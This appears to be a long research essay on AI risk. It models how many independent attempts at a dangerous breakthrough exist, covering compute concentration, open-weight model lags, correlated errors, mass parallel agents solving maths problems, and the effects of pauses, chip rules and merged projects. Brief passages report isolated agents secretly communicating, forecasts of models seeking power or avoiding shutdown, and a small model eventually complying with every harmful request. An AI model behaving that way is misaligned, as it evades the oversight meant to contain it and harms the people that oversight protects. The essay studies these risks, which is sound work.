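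The chips for more large training runs exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. But five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of that compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A new team would probably have to rent from one of a few owners.

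### Two effects of falling costs

Better algorithms and cheaper chips let more teams reach a given level of AI performance, and they also let the leader go further. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the first the access effect, which occurs because a given level of performance takes less compute each year. They call the second the performance effect, which occurs because a given amount of compute yields better performance each year. In their illustration, a large investor reaches a capability first and is well beyond it by the time a team with a moderate budget gets there.

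To estimate how far smaller teams lag behind the leader, suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 2.5 a year, and every team's compute grows fourfold a year. Each team can then do ten times as much every year, so a team with a tenth of the leader's compute is one year behind, and a team with a hundredth is two years behind. If the smaller team's compute didn't grow at all, a team with a tenth of the leader's compute would take two and a half years to reach the leader's current level.

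The leading team stays ahead while the number of teams that have reached any fixed level of capability keeps growing. If the danger always lies just beyond the best existing system, most of the risk comes from the leader and its closest rivals. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, many other teams will reach that level after the leader does.

### How far behind the open models are

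Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so releasing one spreads its capabilities to people who could never have trained it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many tests. The gap was about three months in October 2025.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier in some specific abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's first comparison of hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October figure of six to seven months for hacking and a September figure of about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

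Even a delay of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leaders improve quickly. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These delays are measured between releases, so they leave out any time a company spends using a model privately.

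Open-weight models are catching up faster than the simple calculation predicts. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, nearly level with the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi used about one eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. The calculation predicts a delay of about 13 months for that difference, but the actual delay was under six months. Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and a model can do better on tests than in real use. Moonshot may also have benefited from the leading developers' work.

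In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that businesses from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies are adopting these models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American systems. The report's main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

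A company that uses a Chinese model to answer customers isn't attempting a dangerous breakthrough, so this adoption doesn't add to the number of attempts. But it shows how hard it would be to count everyone who has a model, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. The committees add that removing a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars of compute. They also cite public reports that an attacker broke into South Korean banks this autumn using a tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

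The report argues for restrictions on Chinese technology, and its authors have a political interest in presenting the threat as large. But its technical claims mostly match the measurements from AISI and Epoch. It says that in September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

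### The case that scale decides

These models reached a level that others had already reached. Whether smaller teams could make a dangerous breakthrough first depends on how much compute the breakthrough requires.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that small teams would struggle. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which is the factor of 2.5 a year in the example above. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, replaced its improvements with older techniques, and measured how much more compute it needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others they found in the literature multiplied that by less than ten, so the total gain at small scale was below a hundredfold.

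Most of the remaining gain came from advances that help more as models grow. The largest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. To reach a modest level of performance, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times less, and at 2017 compute levels its estimated advantage was 77-fold.

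A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year. If a small group had a thousandth of the compute that some capability required, and its budget stayed fixed, better algorithms would take at least 16 years to close the gap at that rate. At 2.5-fold a year, they would take less than eight years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of this idea in a formula:

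C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is the capability of a model, T its training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. If capability worked this way, a small team would gain almost nothing from a brilliant idea. If T is 10, improving A from 10 to 1,000 leaves C at 100, because the team lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If T is 1,000, the same improvement raises C from 10,000 to a million.

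The paper also offers an explanation that is more favourable to small teams. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and looking for ways to improve them. If so, the record reflects what they searched for, and algorithms that work well on little compute could remain undiscovered. Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so their results for large models are extrapolations. They also studied only the initial training on large amounts of text, which leaves out later advances such as training models to reason.

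Large budgets help AI companies find ideas as well as use them. *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, partly to check whether methods still work at scale. Modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. The essay concludes that smaller developers probably can't fully make up for having a tenth as much compute, but doesn't rule it out.

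### The case that one idea would be enough

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) takes the opposite view, that a small team might build a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months, using very little compute. Byrnes, who studies how the human brain works to make AI safe, expects this to come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI. He argues in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (2025) that large language models will plateau.

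The brain is the strongest evidence for this position, since it shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts. One common but very uncertain estimate is that it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years of learning would then take about 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of what Kimi K2.5 took to train. Hundreds of companies and universities could afford that much computation if they knew how to use it.

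Small teams don't know how the brain is designed, and finding out may be the most expensive part of copying it. The brain took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and a team copying it might need thousands of failed experiments. Even an idea that is cheap to test may come from a large company. Google researchers trained the original Transformer in a few days on eight chips, which many universities could have done. Large companies also employ many of the best researchers and could quickly adopt a rival's published idea.

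Language models have kept improving so far. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and that month AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability. This counts against the prediction of a plateau, but a cheaper method could exist even if the expensive one keeps working.

Several kinds of evidence could help decide between the two views. The most direct would be a yearly record of the best result anyone can get from a fixed, modest amount of compute, without training on the outputs of larger models. Fast improvement would support Byrnes, and slow improvement would support Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers could also check whether each new method's advantage grows or shrinks with scale. A history of past breakthroughs would help too, if it recorded how much compute each team used to find the idea rather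 than how much others later used to exploit it.

Existing comparisons don't settle this question. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 still scored slightly lower, so compute alone doesn't determine how well a model scores. But Kimi K2.5 came out six months later, and its makers could learn from everything published in between.

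### How independent the developers are

AI developers' successes and failures are linked in many ways. Most developers build Transformers, train them on much the same internet text and read the same papers. Researchers move between companies, taking their knowledge with them. One developer's success also shows the others what is possible. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several rivals had their own within months, some using several times less compute. AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese companies began building such models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to get close to the best open-weight models.

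Some developers also train on the outputs of their rivals' models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude, and the House report says major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect such data from American models. Epoch's essay estimates that this can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. A follower that relies on it is not an independent attempt, because it would slow down if the leader stopped or kept its models private. It is also unlikely to reach an ability first, since it learns from models that already have it.

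Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar finished models are by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models given 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random choices among the wrong answers would match 33 percent of the time. Among 349 models given a different set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 to 7 percentage points, and so did models with the same basic design. The most accurate models had the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

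Part of this agreement could arise without any shared training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong answers attracts 75 percent of those who err and the other two attract 12.5 percent each. Two independent test-takers would then give the same wrong answer on 59 percent of the questions they both miss. This may also help explain why accurate models agree so much, since the questions they still get wrong tend to have a tempting wrong answer. The extra agreement between models from the same company is better evidence of shared causes, but it is fairly small.

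Kim and colleagues simulated firms that ranked the same applicants with randomly chosen language models and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). The share in the simulation was about 20 percent, as if there were five or six independent firms. Some of that overlap in rejections is reasonable, because a weak applicant should look weak to any competent judge.

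A newer test found that models' errors were even more similar, but it also shows why a second or third attempt can still matter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 percent, the figure that corresponds to the chance of at least one success. Of the questions the best model missed, about five sixths were answered correctly by at least one of the other fourteen, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

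None of these studies measures whether developers make the same research bets. Two companies' models can make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same text, even while one company is also testing a radically different design. Companies with quite different models can still depend on the same assumption that more compute will keep helping. The studies also include only finished, released models, and a failed research project usually leaves no model to test. To estimate the effective number of attempts, researchers would need the companies' private records of what they tried and why it failed.

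### An illustrative estimate

The earlier rank calculation can be adapted to AI using Epoch's chip estimates for the five leading developers. The figures for everyone else are invented for illustration. They assume 15 mid-sized developers, each with a tenth of the leader's compute, and 1,000 small groups, each with one ten-thousandth of the leader's compute.

If the breakthrough needs frontier compute, a team's chance might grow with the square of its compute. If a new idea matters more than compute, the chance might grow only with the square root, which would give each small group 1 percent of the leader's chance. The table shows each group's share of the total hazard if all the teams are independent.

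| Teams | Frontier compute needed (square) | Proportional to compute | New idea needed (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| Next four developers | 60% | 49% | 17% |
| 15 mid-sized developers | 5% | 29% | 25% |
| 1,000 small groups | almost 0% | 2% | 53% |

The leader accounts for well under half of the hazard in every column. When frontier compute is needed, this is entirely because it has four close rivals. A rule for the five largest developers would cover 95 percent of the hazard in that case, but only 22 percent when a new idea is enough. The result in the new-idea column also depends on the invented number of small groups, whose share would be 10 percent if there were 100 of them and 92 percent if there were 10,000.

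The small groups also all depend on a cheap route to the breakthrough, which may not exist. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it does, and that the leader's hazard is 1 percent a year either way. If the route exists, the thousand groups have a combined hazard of 10 percent a year, and otherwise they have almost none. Their chance of success within ten years is then about 13 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the leader. Having ten times as many groups would raise their chance only to 20 percent.

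## Many attempts inside one AI organisation

The illustrative estimate above gives each developer one hazard rate, however many projects it runs. This is reasonable when every attempt needs its own group of researchers. But an AI developer can now run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the number of attempts can grow a thousandfold without any new teams.

### Four thousand open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all produced by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one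 agent (an AI system that works through a task by itself).

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 63 percent of the 372 results are full solutions, covering 6 percent of the problems attempted, and another 27 percent solve special cases. At least three results, fewer than one per thousand attempts, are important enough to deserve a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Someone who had tried a hundred problems picked at random from the list would have had about a 7 percent chance of getting one of those three.

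The attempts were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the whole search cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem solved or advanced. One more expensive result was the model's proof that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says it did not find this proof by its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that the proof took far more than three hours.

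The number of failures is the most useful figure in the release, because successes alone can't give a success rate. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the cost per problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many problems it had paid for without finding a solution. The success rate also depends on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues mention a 45 percent success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement, so the 9 percent should be read as the rate for one model on one list of problems.

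### Why mathematics is an imperfect guide

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and 42 percent of the October results came with a complete proof of this kind. Checking is much harder in some dangerous fields, because a new pathogen has to spread in living hosts and a new way to train AI may need expensive experiments.

Suppose a model proposes 4,000 designs and each has a 0.1 percent chance of working. If the developer can test them all, it has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one that works. If it can test only 40 and cannot tell which are promising, the chance is 4 percent. Being able to generate ideas easily therefore adds most to the risk where testing them is easy too. Software attacks are closer to mathematics, where ideas are easy to check, because an attacker can try them on a copy of the target.

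Failed proofs also harm nobody, whereas a failed experiment with a pathogen might infect someone. The October search had 4,000 targets, while a dangerous breakthrough may depend on one problem that is much harder than most.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is a better example of a search with one target. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the company used 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that adds up to about a hundred years of continuous work.

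### How success grows with repeated tries

Repeated tries at a single problem follow the same formula as tries by independent teams. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after k tries is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave language models repeated tries at mathematics and programming problems. The failure rate averaged over many problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in tries reduced it by about the same factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained how both patterns can hold at once.

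This happens because problems differ greatly in difficulty. If p is the model's chance of solving a given problem on a single try, then after k tries it has solved nearly all the problems with p well above 1/k and hardly any with p well below it. The share still unsolved is therefore close to the share with p below 1/k, and how fast it falls depends on how many very hard problems there are.

To derive the power law, let f(p) describe how the single-try chances are distributed across problems. The average share still unsolved is:

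U(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

Suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) when p is near zero, where C and b are positive constants. When k is large, only small values of p matter, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Substituting u = pk gives:

U(k) ≈ C × k^(−b) × ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du

The remaining integral does not depend on k, so the unsolved share falls as k^(−b). When b is smaller, more of the problems are very hard and the share falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law only if the single-try chances are distributed this way near zero.

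The table shows three sets of problems, each with an average 10 percent chance of success on the first try. The last column uses a beta distribution (a = 0.1, b = 0.9), in which about three fifths of the problems have a chance below 1 percent.

| Tries per problem | Unsolved if every chance is 10% | Unsolved if chances are spread evenly from 0 to 20% | Unsolved if most problems are very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
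| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 42% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 5% | 59% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 0.5% | 47% |

Any of these sets could produce a first run that solves about 9 percent of problems, as OpenAI's did. If each set had 4,000 problems, a hundred tries at each problem would leave almost none unsolved in the first set, about 200 in the second and about 2,400 in the third. The October results are therefore weak evidence of what a hundred times as much computing would have achieved.

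Repeated failure on one problem is also evidence that the problem is hard. After a hundred failures, the chance that the next try succeeds is still 10 percent in the first set, but it has fallen to 1 percent in the second and 0.1 percent in the third.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that the AI models were supposed to refuse. For each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with more tries, as expected. The average failure rates followed power laws, except for that of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, which complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of tries. With no very hard requests to slow the decline, its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

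### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Repeated attempts also matter for accidents and misuse, because a model that almost never behaves dangerously may still do so if people use it often enough. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send it billions a day. By the 3/N rule from the virus laboratories, a model that had no failures in 1,000 test queries could still have a failure rate of 0.3 percent. At that rate, a million queries would produce 3,000 failures.

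In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating the chance that the model would misbehave on each query, rather than recording only whether it did. They estimate this by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. A query that seems not to cause misbehaviour may turn out to cause it once in 10,000 tries.

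The forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest chances. Jones and colleagues convert each chance p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory (the statistics of rare extremes) predicts that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line at high enough scores. So they fit a line through the ten points and extend it to the score that only, say, one query in 100,000 would exceed.

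This means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in a thousand has a one in 10,000 chance. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases would take it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst query in 10,000 should have about a 0.2 percent chance and the worst in 100,000 about a 1.7 percent chance.

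Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and comparing forecasts from small samples with the results from larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings in their main test of the worst query, 72 percent of forecasts were that close.

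The forecasts in the main test were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If 72 percent of them were within one power of ten, the rest must have been off by more than a factor of a thousand on average. The method usually erred on the side of caution, underestimating the risk only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

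The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself, but answers to such questions may not predict what an agent does in a long task. The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries, whereas attackers will change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase.

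In their results, the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one. The same applies to a developer's own agents. If they carry out a million tasks a day and each task has a one in a billion chance of causing serious harm, the chance of serious harm at least once in a year is about 31 percent.

### Whether parallel agents are independent

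Copies of one model are like the hundred teams on a shared route, because they have the same training and so share the same blind spots. Repeated attempts at a problem are independent in a narrow sense, since each answer is a fresh random draw with the same p. But if the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, p is close to zero for every copy.

Using a second model can then help more than running more copies of the first. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of having the necessary idea and, if it has the idea, a 10 percent chance of succeeding on each try. A hundred tries with one model give about a 50 percent chance of at least one success, and a thousand tries give about the same chance. Fifty tries with each of two models give about a 75 percent chance if the models' blind spots are independent. The actual gain is probably smaller, since models from different companies often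 make the same mistakes.

The 372 problems are also not independent attempts, because one mistake can affect several results and one success can depend on others. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which concerns whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the release.

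Agents that communicate are even less independent. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating with one another. Agents that communicate can spread errors, but they can also share useful discoveries and tell each other which approaches have failed. An organisation can also assign each agent a different approach, as the single sponsor does in Dasgupta and Maskin's work on research portfolios. Ten thousand agents could then have a better chance of solving some problems than ten thousand independent attempts would, but barely a better chance than a single attempt if their model cannot solve the problem.

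### What this means for the leader's share

If the number of attempts grows with compute, the organisation with the most compute may both lead the field and make most of the attempts. A developer with ten times a rival's compute can run ten times as many attempts. If its better model is also ten times as likely to succeed on each one, its hazard is about a hundred times as high, as long as success remains unlikely. This is one way the chance of a breakthrough could grow with the square of compute, as it does in the column of the earlier estimate where the five largest developers account for 95 percent of the hazard.

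When one AI organisation makes many attempts, a count of teams leaves out most of them. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, one developer that makes 4,000 attempts is more likely to succeed than a thousand small groups that make one each. But only that developer would hold whatever it finds, and its managers can start or stop all 4,000 attempts with one decision. Many attempts in one place therefore raise the risk of discovery without adding decision-makers who might each misjudge whether to go ahead.

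But the leader's advantage may not last. At a few hundred dollars per attempt, a start-up with a model as good as OpenAI's could afford thousands. OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind the October results. If it does so as a paid service, many more people will be able to make attempts, but on computers that OpenAI controls and can monitor. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone with enough chips will be able to make attempts without OpenAI's knowledge.

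## What different restrictions do to the total risk

A restriction can reduce the number of attempts, the chance that each one succeeds, the leader's hazard, the shared chance that a route works, or the harm that follows a success. The same restriction can greatly reduce the risk in one field and barely change it in another.

### The same cut in different fields

The table applies two cuts to fields from the earlier examples.

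| Field | Chance of at least one success | With half as many teams | With half the chance per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent teams at 0.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 independent teams at 0.1% | 95% | 78% | 78% |
| 100 teams on one route (1% likely to work, 10% each if it does) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| A leader at 5% and 200 others at 0.05% | 14% | 9.6% (leader unaffected) | 7.3% |

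Halving the field of 3,000 teams would lower the risk by 17 percentage points, to 78 percent. A second halving would lower it by 25 points, to 53 percent, and a third would lower it to 31 percent. In a crowded field, weak measures therefore reduce the risk more in combination than their separate effects suggest. To reduce the risk to 10 percent, a regulator would have to stop all but about 105 of the teams.

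On the shared route, only a change in the chance that the route works makes much difference. A government can't change what is physically possible, but it may be able to control an ingredient that every team needs. If such a control had an even chance of holding against all the teams together, it would cut the risk in the field of 3,000 from 95 to 48 percent. Inspections that stopped each team half the time, independently of the others, would cut it only to 78 percent. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes the partial success of nuclear controls to a similar bottleneck, enriched uranium. Enforcing those controls still took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

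In the field with a leader, stopping the leader lowers the risk from 14 to 9.5 percent if the smaller teams carry on as before. Stopping 100 of the 200 smaller teams instead lowers it by almost exactly as much. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American AI companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If stopping the leader also halved the other teams' chances, the risk would fall to 4.9 percent. But if the leader's staff and customers moved to the other teams and raised their chances by half, the risk would be 13.9 percent, almost the same as with the leader still running.

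Halving the harm that a success causes halves the expected harm in every row of the table, even where a success is nearly certain.

### A delay by one developer

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The delay runs from November to January, lasts at least six weeks, and is meant mainly to let Anthropic improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

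The estimated effect on the field is much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, though he says the model's estimate is probably slightly too low. Anthropic is postponing a training run but continuing its research, so its staff can keep testing ideas on existing models and use what they learn when the run begins.

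Repeated delays have a larger effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project to cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research.

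| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

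A 14-day wait does more than a single six-week delay because it applies to each new model, and slower research at one stage also postpones the next. But its effect is still limited because researchers can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

The cap has the largest effect because it directly reduces the resources for research. Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research. If quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, as Gan assumes, a cut from 64 to 15 percent would roughly halve the company's pace. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project's staff or its model, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

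A delay by one company has even less effect when it has rivals. If a team with a share s of the field's total hazard stops completely for a time t, the field loses s × t of its work. This delays the first success by about s × t on average, as long as the pause is short compared with the expected wait. Anthropic used about 20 percent of the chips of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. If hazard were proportional to chips, stopping all of Anthropic's work for six weeks would delay the first success among the five by about eight days on average.

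A delay estimate also leaves out much of what Anthropic hopes to achieve. Better weight security could keep thieves from becoming additional holders, and better alignment could lower the chance that the finished model causes harm. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If that shift lasts, it could matter more than the postponed run.

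Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much American restraint alone could reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require international coordination. Amodei calls stopping development entirely infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

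Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. If every team can do ten times as much each year, as assumed earlier, a ninefold advantage is worth about eleven months. That is long enough for several delays like Anthropic's, but not for the many years Lifland wants. The advantage would shrink if China pooled its compute or export controls failed, two of the objections Parrack considers.

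### Limits on chips and computing power

The United States tightened its chip controls on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop them getting around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

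The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, and data centres that share work over a network count as one. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Running at 40 percent of full speed, that many chips could do about 10²⁵ operations in a year, half of what GPT-4 took to train. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power for a modest training run or many small experiments without the data centre needing a licence, but far too little to match the leading American developers.

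*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that the chips will reach someone else. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

In the illustrative estimate for AI teams, the 15 mid-sized developers never accounted for more than 29 percent of the total hazard, so a rule that stopped all of them would leave most of the discovery risk with other teams. Limits on followers could do more to reduce the number of holders after the leader succeeds, but only if the followers need large training runs of their own, because the new rule doesn't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model.

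A fixed compute threshold also covers less over time. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and better algorithms reduce that by a factor of 2.5 a year, it will need only 10²⁵ operations two and a half years from now. A law that required a licence above 10²⁶ would then not cover developers who could reach the capability with a tenth of that compute. At the slower rate of 1.5-fold a year, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results, the same tenfold reduction would take nearly six years.

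A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would cover many more models. In Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028, lowering it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would double the number covered. If the danger lies just beyond the best existing system, a fixed threshold covers too many models, because a growing number of those above it are no longer at the frontier.

Cheaper chips also increase the number of teams that can afford a dangerous project. If a dollar buys 40 percent more computing each year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 3.5 annually. A project that costs $100 million today would cost about $670,000 in four years. If a team's budget is inversely proportional to its rank, the number of teams that can afford the project would rise from five to about 750 over the same period. If a restriction cut every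 team's chance of a breakthrough to a tenth, the growth in the number of teams would return the total hazard to its original level in less than two years.

A limit could also apply to what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Better algorithms would not erode such a limit the way they erode a compute limit, because their effect shows up in the measured perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a perplexity limit would help but prefer other measures, partly because developers could game the test. Pachocki acknowledges that the limit would miss advances made after pretraining.

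Most of these limits also depend on knowing what companies do with their chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland warns that a company could evade almost any limit on research inputs by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Auditors could check a few large developers, but not a thousand small groups. As Lawfare points out, licences for releasing models do not address the risks of models that a company uses only internally, and a company can make thousands of attempts with such a model.

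### Merging projects

A government could also reduce the number of attempts by merging several projects into one. UChicago Harris (2026) reports that the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies it is better to have fewer firms and give them enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities.

Merging projects could make a breakthrough more likely unless their behaviour also changes. The five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million chips. If a project's chance of success grows with the square of its compute, a merged project using all those chips would have 4.5 times the combined hazard of the five separate ones. It would have to leave more than half of its chips idle, or use them for other work, to bring the hazard back to its earlier level. Merging leaves the combined hazard unchanged if the chance of success is proportional to compute, and cuts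 it by more than half if the chance grows only with the square root of compute.

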